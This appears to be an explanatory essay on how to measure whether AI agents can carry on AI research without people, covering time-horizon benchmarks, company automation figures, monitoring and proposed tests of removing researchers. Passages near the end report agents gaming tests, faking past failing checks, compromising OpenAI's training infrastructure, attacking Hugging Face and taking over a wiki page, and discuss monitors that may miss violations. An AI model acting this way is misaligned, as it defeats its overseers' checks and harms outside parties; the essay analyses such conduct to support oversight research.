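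Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%. When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If the ratio between them is still the same, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%.

The 80% horizon may be far shorter still on the work that AI companies actually give their agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the companies' own data to estimate it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam extrapolated those longer figures from other test scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on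 METR's original tasks.

#### Where the tasks run out

METR needs tasks that the best agents fail, and in 2026 it began to run out of them. It estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used before November. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit.

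The results also came to depend more on how METR analysed them. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

The new tasks extend the range, but most of their lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, not measured times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in human times could affect horizons in METR's earlier data. If all the times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

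Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the trend is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which complicates forecasts that extend the trend.

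#### What 50% success means

When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if the agent had a 50% chance on every attempt at every task. In that case, five attempts would give it a 97% chance of at least one success, and an agent that could recognise a correct answer would only need to keep trying.

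GPT-5 would not have got past about two-thirds, however many attempts it made. Without people to take over the tasks that agents always fail, a project stops at the first such task unless the agents can find a way round it.

### From 50% to 99%

A project without people needs much better odds than 50% on each of its parts. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to calculate it instead. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of success then falls with the length of the task in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

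Chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, we can rearrange the formula:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

- **80% success:** 16 hours × 0.322 = about 5 hours.
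- **99% success:** 16 hours × 0.0145 = about 14 minutes.

By the same formula, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 11,000 hours, more than five working years, to have a 99% chance of completing a month's work (160 hours).

Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's original data well. A plausible explanation is that a long task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt.

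Later evidence counts against a constant failure rate. From GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks doesn't fit the model either. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the success rate on the longer tasks should have been about 21%. On short tasks, the agents did worse than the model predicts. If they succeed 46% of the time at three hours, their 80% horizon should be about 50 minutes, but Naam calculates 16. However, researchers choose what to delegate, so the long tasks may have been unusually suitable for agents.

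Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls over the course of a task. If so, agents do better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. We would expect this if agents can do some tasks and not others, as with GPT-5. Agents that cannot do a task tend to fail early, so those still running are mostly on tasks they can finish.

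The table compares the two assumptions for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The falling failure rate follows a standard formula, with the rate of decline chosen to match GPT-5's two horizons.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 4% |

The figures of 5 hours and 14 minutes are therefore probably too high. The 99% estimates are especially uncertain because they come from extending a curve far beyond the success rates METR measured.

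### Tasks that agents can check themselves

Agents often complete certain software engineering (SWE) tasks that are much longer than METR's horizons suggest they can manage. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt describes these tasks as needing few new ideas and having results that an agent can check easily and cheaply. As of March 2026, he put the 50% horizon on them at somewhere between a month and several years, if the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be 4 times.

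The agent succeeds by writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails until the program works. It may still make poor decisions, but the tests catch many of them. In the terms of the 100-step project, its repair rate is high enough to make up for a mediocre error rate. If it detected and repaired every error, the length of the task would not affect its reliability.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 working years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. In one case, their software matched or nearly matched an established commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop before attempting the harder improvements. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions at the start and later had to remind the agents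 what to prioritise, to keep going and to tidy their code. He thought that 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot.

Even on these tasks, agents are far from dependable. Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon at the end of 2026 to be hours or days, compared with years or decades at 50%. A company could use such an agent for a project it might otherwise never attempt, but could not leave it in charge of a program on which all its other research depended.

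Greenblatt also gave the agents an AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised thoroughly. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. Tests could show whether a change had worked but not which change to try next, and the agents had trouble finding good ideas and deciding how long to spend on each. They also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

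Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of today's AI research consists purely of tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. One such task is rewriting the code for an experiment to run faster, since an agent can compare the output with that of a slower version known to work. Others are building simple internal tools and trying different prompts against a cheap benchmark. It is harder to check whether a practice environment teaches a model the right lesson. Checking an improvement to a full-scale training run takes expensive experiments, so the agent cannot keep trying until something works.

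Even an automatic check may need human review. Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, so METR searches its results for signs of this and has several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a horizon. A research system without people would have to detect such cheating itself, including by its own agents.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included some tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design a new test of AI abilities that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse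 than people. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it cannot yet estimate how fast models are improving at them.

Results are similar on real office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

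Real tasks also depend on knowledge that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. METR likens its time estimates to those for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project beyond the instructions. An experienced researcher remembers earlier experiments and knows what colleagues mean by a vague request. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people graded the whole result than when a program checked it. A code change can pass every test and still be unusable because it doesn't fit the rest of the code.

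This helps explain why agents can complete a week-long test task and still fail half of the three-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. OpenAI's figures for unassisted work also exclude successes that needed help, which made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier count, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

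An agent can write code well and still be unreliable at some coding tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If a project needed one task of each kind and the two results were independent, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time.

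The strongest models still have these weaknesses. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended one. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

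### When people cannot check everything

At most software companies, a colleague reads each change to the code before it goes into use. This catches mistakes that tests miss, but agents have greatly increased the amount of code to read. If engineers at Anthropic merge eight times as much code as before, someone who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would need eight hours to read it all as carefully. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

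Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. To test this, the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site. Automated review would have caught about a third of those bugs before they reached users.

That would be a valuable addition to human review but a weak replacement for it. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a reviewer catches a third of them, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an uncaught mistake rises from 37% to only 51%. The reviewer may catch more than a third of ordinary mistakes, since the bugs in Anthropic's test had already escaped the company's engineers and were probably harder than average to find. But a flawed experiment can look like a success, unlike a bug that takes down a website, and Anthropic's test doesn't show how many flawed experiments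 an automated reviewer would catch.

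## Checking how much research runs unattended

Agents and automated reviewers still miss too many mistakes for a company to leave its research to them, so people monitor the work and intervene by correcting it, redirecting it or taking over. Research runs unattended when agents start, continue and finish it without any intervention. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how close their research is to running unattended, but they measured different things.

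### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The company intends to update its figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). IT之家 describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, including work logs and Slack messages.
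2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 nodes, or categories. The most detailed level has 378 of them, which works out at about 40 sampled tasks each.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, rated the work on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

In August, the judge rated 26% of the work at level 4, where AI leads, up from less than 1% in February. It rated none at level 5, full autonomy. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3, where AI collaborates.

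People still supervise and correct work at level 4, so the 26% is not the share of research that would carry on if they left. They also lead or closely direct most of the other work, including some that the AI-led tasks presumably depend on.

Claude, Anthropic's model, both investigates the tasks and rates them, so it is judging its own role. If it misunderstands how a team works, a second instance of Claude may well make the same mistake. Relying on written records could also lead it to give AI too much credit, because an agent logs everything it does, but nothing records a researcher talking a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch.

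The result also depends on where the judge draws the line between levels 3 and 4, and many real tasks must fall close to that line. If a tenth of the work rated level 3 belonged at level 4, AI would lead about 32% of the work. If a quarter of the work rated level 4 belonged at level 3, AI would lead about 20%.

A sharp cutoff can also exaggerate a trend. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have raised them all to level 4 within a few months. AI's part in the research has clearly grown, but it may have grown less than 26-fold.

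*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the index, lists what outsiders would need to check it. Companies would have to agree on a common method, and a third party or another company's model would have to test the judge. People could also test the judge's reliability by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to host outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessors have.

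The zero at level 5 is the most believable of these figures, because a judge that favoured AI would have made it too high. It also agrees with METR's assessment of Anthropic, although Globaia reports that Anthropic researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" in autonomous work. That assessment is not fully independent of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

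### OpenAI's agent hours and interventions

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures only how long its agents run. Before June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. This total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start.

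The figure of 3.1 per researcher measures how long agents run, which can be much more or less than the time a person would need for the same work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run is slow. The agent starts four subagents to test different explanations, and all five run for 4 hours. They have used 20 agent-hours, or 2.5 agent-workdays, to answer a question that an engineer who knew the system might have settled in one hour. On another task, an agent might take an hour to write a tool that would have taken the same engineer a week. Running time also includes failed attempts and time that agents spend waiting for experiments to finish.

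The ratio can rise even if agents become no more independent. The ratio would double if every researcher ran twice as many agents. It would also double if OpenAI dismissed half its researchers and kept the same number of agents running, even if research slowed badly.

How often people intervene is better evidence of whether the agents need them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort agent sessions by whether they succeeded and how long each task would have taken a person, excluding sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

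For example, suppose agents succeed at 100 such tasks, and people step in once on 50 of them for ten minutes each:

- **Time people spend intervening:** 50 × 10 minutes = about 8 hours.
- **Time people would have needed to do those 50 tasks themselves:** 50 × 4 to 8 hours = 200 to 400 hours.

The researchers save at least 96% of their time on these tasks, and yet half of the successes may have depended on them.

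Some interventions don't rescue a failing task, though, because researchers also interrupt agents when they change their minds or lose patience with an agent that would have found its own mistake. To separate these cases, a company could have software decide at random whether to allow each intervention a researcher wanted to make, then compare how the two groups of tasks turned out. A company would probably not want to do this with an expensive training run, but little would be lost by doing it with everyday coding.

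A falling rate of interventions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude may need less help, or staff may be checking less. If they stopped checking altogether, interventions would fall to zero even if Claude had not improved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the rate doesn't show whether people understand the code or only react when the output looks wrong. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

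### An experiment that agents ran themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents carried out an open-ended research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The project had a built-in score. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A good method of supervision would bring the strong model close to the ceiling even though it had only the weak model to learn from. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

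Gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6% on the underlying task, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. The agents designed every experiment themselves, and Anthropic says that people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

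This is much better evidence of unattended research than a count of agent hours. The agents went from ideas to results and back many times and ended up far ahead of two people who knew the subject, although several conditions helped them.

The agents had much more working time than the researchers. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, they spent 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' total. Nobody knows how much of the gap they would have closed in ten weeks. The result shows that agents could keep making progress for a long time without help, which is what matters for unattended operation, but it doesn't show that they made more progress per hour than the researchers.

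People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents could tell at any point how well a method was doing and how far it was from the best possible result. Researchers rarely have this information. A team that wants its model to repair software better has to build the test first, and it doesn't know the best possible result, so it can't use that to decide when to stop.

The agents may also have needed help producing varied ideas. An AI-written summary of Anthropic's study, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* (2026), reports that giving the agents different starting prompts kept them from converging on the same ideas and led to more breakthroughs. If people wrote those prompts, they helped choose the research directions.

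The most serious limitation is that the winning technique did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. According to the summary, the agents tended to exploit features of the particular set-up instead of finding methods that worked in general. The agents had done the task they were scored on. But if Anthropic wanted a technique it could use, the project was still unfinished when the score reached 97%, because someone had to find out that the technique failed elsewhere and decide what to try next.

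OpenAI's agents have worked for days at a time on open problems in mathematics, where conditions are even better for unattended work. The goal is fixed once someone has stated the theorem, and a computer can check every line of a proof if the agents write it in a suitable formal language. Agents can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and waste only compute. Without a formal check, mistakes can get through in mathematics too, like the sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts. These runs are good evidence that agents can stay productive for days when they can check their own work. They are weaker evidence about AI research, where checking a result may require a large training run.

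### What brings unattended work to an end

Sometimes the agents get stuck. They may run out of ideas, repeat one another's experiments, or stop before the difficult part, as Greenblatt's did on his large software projects. Cotra expects this would happen if agents took over all of AI research today. Getting stuck wastes compute but is fairly easy to notice because progress stops.

Gaming the score is harder to notice because progress appears to continue. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports of models that left programs incomplete or faked their way past failing tests. Suppose an agent is building bug-repair exercises and finds that the automatic check accepts an empty file. A model trained on those exercises will learn to submit empty files, and its score will rise. If no supervisor opens a few of the files, other agents could spend weeks building on a worthless result.

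A company may also have to stop agents that are making good progress if they do things they have no permission to do. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied containers, the sealed-off software environments in which models run code during training. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

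Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Until 6 August, most compute for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures. Fortune (2026) links the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had launched on their own from a test environment. Fortune also reports that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the takeover.

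More capable agents would not necessarily have kept the training service running for longer. They might get stuck less often but would also be better at finding ways around restrictions. OpenAI's staff had to decide that the breach was serious enough to justify losing several weeks' training, and then rebuild the environment. A company without researchers would need another way to make that decision.

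Automated systems already do most of the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone had about 30,000 agents running at once in August. A monitor checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, of which about 50 reach a person.

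People therefore look at roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000. This may be enough if the monitors pick the right 50 transcripts, but the published figures don't show how many violations the monitors miss. Park notes that checking this would require Anthropic to publish how often its monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour and to let an independent team try to get past them.

### People who add to output and people who keep control

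OpenAI's staff slowed the company's research when they closed its training service. If output were all that mattered, the company might have done better that month without them. To judge whether AI research needs people, we therefore have to distinguish between people who keep the research from slowing or stopping and people who keep it under control, even if they slow it down.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A company could still employ people to approve large training runs, investigate incidents and decide what to release, even after it could remove them all without losing output. OpenAI, for example, plans an automated researcher that is supposed to work under human supervision. Outsiders who saw that such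 a company still employed hundreds of researchers could wrongly conclude that AI was unable to continue the research without them.

If a company dismissed its oversight staff and output held up for six months, this would show that the staff weren't needed for output, but not whether the research was safe without them, because serious failures may be too rare to show up in that time.

In practice, one person often fills both roles. A researcher who reads every experiment's results to plan the next one will also notice when something looks wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that people who no longer do the research themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. Automated researchers would also produce more work to check.

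Suppose ten researchers each spend 8 hours a week checking results, or 80 hours in all. AI agents take over the rest of their work, and the company keeps two of the researchers to check results full time, which still adds up to 80 hours a week. But if the agents produce five times as many results as before, each result gets a fifth of the checking time it used to, from people who no longer run experiments themselves.

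Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. They think automation could also narrow this gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Researchers who spend less time writing code could spend more time checking, but they could equally start more projects, which would leave them with even more to check.

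Anthropic seems to be heading towards less human involvement. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI. He puts Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4". At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people set the aims and intervene only when something unusual happens. Bodkin and colleagues object that the steps include no check on whether anyone understands the work.

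The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors pick a finished piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without help from AI. They need to understand the design and what the code does thoroughly, and the main findings well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it. A team that keeps failing loses permission to release anything.

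Some evidence supports this worry. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Learning a library is very different from running a research programme, so the size of the effect at an AI company is unknown.

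An audit would at least show whether the people kept for oversight could do the job. It would also take up researchers' time and hold back results that work, so a company that adopted audits when its competitors didn't would expect to fall behind. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the loss of oversight.

### Taking people away and measuring the loss

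None of the measurements so far tells us what would happen if people left. The direct way to find out is to withdraw them from part of the research for a set period. A company could do this with a bounded programme, such as improving how well small models repair software:

1. Before the test, the company writes down what counts as progress, how much compute the programme gets and how long the test will last.
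2. It sets up several similar programmes and decides at random which of them will keep their researchers.
3. Agents run the others without research advice of any kind. That rules out hints in chat messages, help with a crashed job and new instructions when a project stalls.
4. A few people watch for danger. They may stop the agents but may not help them, and they record every time they do so.
5. At the end, researchers who don't know which results came from which programme test them on new bugs and on larger models.

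The third and fourth rules separate people needed for output from people kept for oversight. If the agents make good progress but the people overseeing them have to shut them down twice, the company has learned that this programme needs supervision but not researchers.

The length of the test matters as much as the total loss. The table shows how progress might go over three months, in invented units.

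| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and agents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | – |
| Agents that get stuck | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 73% |
| Agents that continue slowly | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 80% |

The agents in the second row lose less of the total, but they have stopped by the third month. Only the agents in the last row may have reached adequacy. A one-month test would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

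To test for parity, the company would also need programmes in which people worked without AI, since parity compares the loss from removing people with the loss from removing AI. These programmes would be harder to arrange. Many of the developers in METR's trial refused to give up AI for half of their tasks, and researchers at an AI company would be asked to give it up for three months.

Research progress is also uneven, since one lucky idea can be worth more than months of ordinary work. A company would therefore need many programmes to tell a 20% loss from no loss, but fewer to find out whether the agents stop completely.

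A good result would still apply only to the programme the company tested. The agents would be using a computing cluster that people elsewhere kept running, and somebody would have chosen a subject that suited the agents. Google's threshold for automation has the same weakness. A company could reduce the problem by widening its test in stages, first to neighbouring programmes and then to the infrastructure they share. Each stage would make the test more informative, but also more expensive and more dangerous.

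Companies could begin with evidence they already have from weekends and holidays, when most researchers are away but agents can keep running. Comparing what agents achieve on the first and last days of a long break would indicate how soon they run out of useful things to do, but only roughly, because researchers often queue up work before they leave.

### Warning signs without a full test

If companies will not withdraw their researchers, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they think are most useful in combination. Several of them bear on whether people are still necessary, but each can mislead:

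| Metric | What it tracks | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | What people spend their hours on | A decision that takes minutes may still be essential |
| Researcher headcount | How many people do the research | A company may keep people for oversight alone |
| Capital share | How much of the research budget goes on capital, such as compute, and not on staff | It also rises when chips get more expensive |
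| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI influences the most important choices | People may approve AI's advice without examining it |
| AI permission lists | What agents are allowed to do | Agents may be unable to do what they are allowed to |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI undermines the research process | A fall may mean that monitors catch less |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Which defects got past review, and for how long | Results arrive only after the damage |

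Combining metrics can reveal things that a single metric would miss. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work. Similarly, a fall in interventions would be reassuring only if later reviews didn't find more mistakes. They also suggest testing oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether the company's usual checks catch it.

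Companies already have most of the data for headcount, compute and capital share. They may not want competitors to see it, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

The CSET workshop arrived at a similar programme. Toner and colleagues divide the indicators to watch into measures of AI's general abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. The workshop found the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient. The public learns about automation inside companies almost entirely from what those companies choose to release, and the transparency laws passed by the time of the report did not focus on this automation.

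Better data may not settle the argument either. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagreed about how AI research works, so they could draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. Suppose the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from 26% to 60%. Someone who expects full automation would conclude that AI was most of the way there, while someone who expects a plateau would reply that AI had taken the easy tasks first and that the remaining 40% contained everything that mattered. Withdrawing people from a research programme would test these views, because they predict very different losses in research progress.

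Companies have little reason to run such a test when it would first give a positive result. Cotra argues that AI research could therefore reach adequacy without anyone noticing. In the invented figures used earlier to compare the thresholds, a company at adequacy would have to give up 95% of its progress to discover that its AIs could make the other 5% alone. Its daily work would not change when it reached adequacy, since people would still be correcting agents and choosing experiments.

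A company might not seriously consider working without its researchers until it reached parity. An organisation with no AI researchers would lose nothing by letting agents try. With enough compute and a stolen copy of a leading model, it could discover that agents had crossed the threshold before the company that built the model did.

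## Checking whether AI can choose what to research

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem. Choosing well takes research taste, the skill of judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic counts research taste among the advantages people still have over Claude.

Besides lacking taste, agents often need help even after someone has decided what needs doing. People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. But execution is improving quickly, so it matters whether agents that could carry out any experiment would still need people to choose which ones to run.

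### Getting better at a fixed goal

Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model shows how quickly execution is improving. Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, lists the average results in a separate essay, *Automating AI Research*:

| Date | Model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9 times |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 times |
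| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 times |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52 times |

Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups in real training, because they depend heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52-fold speed-up means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. The code that trains a company's largest models is unlikely to be that inefficient, since engineers have strong reasons to optimise it.

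The model's 52-times speed-up also doesn't mean it is 13 times as good an engineer as a skilled researcher, who would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. The researcher's version removes 75% of the running time and the model's removes 98%, and the researcher might get much further in a week.

The test requires little research taste, because Anthropic has already set the goal and the model can check whether an idea works by running the code and timing it.

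### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested judgement more directly using real research sessions from January to March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

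Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won in 51% of the 129 moments. Mythos Preview won in 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more moments. With so few moments, chance could shift either percentage by 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that the model chooses better than researchers in general. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' choices beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

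How a model would do over a whole session depends on how common detours are. Suppose they make up a tenth of a researcher's decisions, all the other decisions are strong, and the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. Then:

Share of decisions where the model is better = 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

The model would win half the time only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all decisions. Real sessions also include many unremarkable decisions that fit neither group, and nobody knows how the model would do on those.

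Hindsight probably also biases the judge. It is shown where the researcher's step led, but has to estimate where the model's would have led, because nobody tried it. The model's step probably looks better when the researcher's is known to have failed and worse when it is known to have worked, which would raise the 64% and lower the 20%. A Claude judge might also give higher ratings to reasoning that resembles its own, although the result on the strong moments rules out a judge that always picks Claude. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same moments.

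These are also fairly small choices. In each session, a person had already decided that the crash or the bad score was worth investigating.

### How much planning agents do

OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. Fortune described this as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, but OpenAI had measured the amount of text.

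The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said that high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. Even if agents did all the planning, it might still be a tiny fraction of their output. For example, a project might produce a million words of code and reports from a 2,000-word plan. The plan would be 0.2% of the text whether or not an agent wrote it.

More useful measures would be how often researchers adopt a direction that an agent proposed, and how those projects turn out. Until OpenAI publishes such data, its statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence than the planning share.

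### Choosing experiments for a given problem

Most tests of AI research combine choosing an experiment with carrying it out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed AI coder writes and runs them. The eight tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, an AI chip.

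Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coder, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed for the same result:

Compute multiplier = expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

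This is the best evidence that AI can already design experiments as well as good researchers do when given a problem and a reliable score, but it is weaker evidence about research without such a score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts in the baseline could see their scores. But the hidden-score tasks resemble work at AI companies, where researchers usually have to build their own measures of progress.

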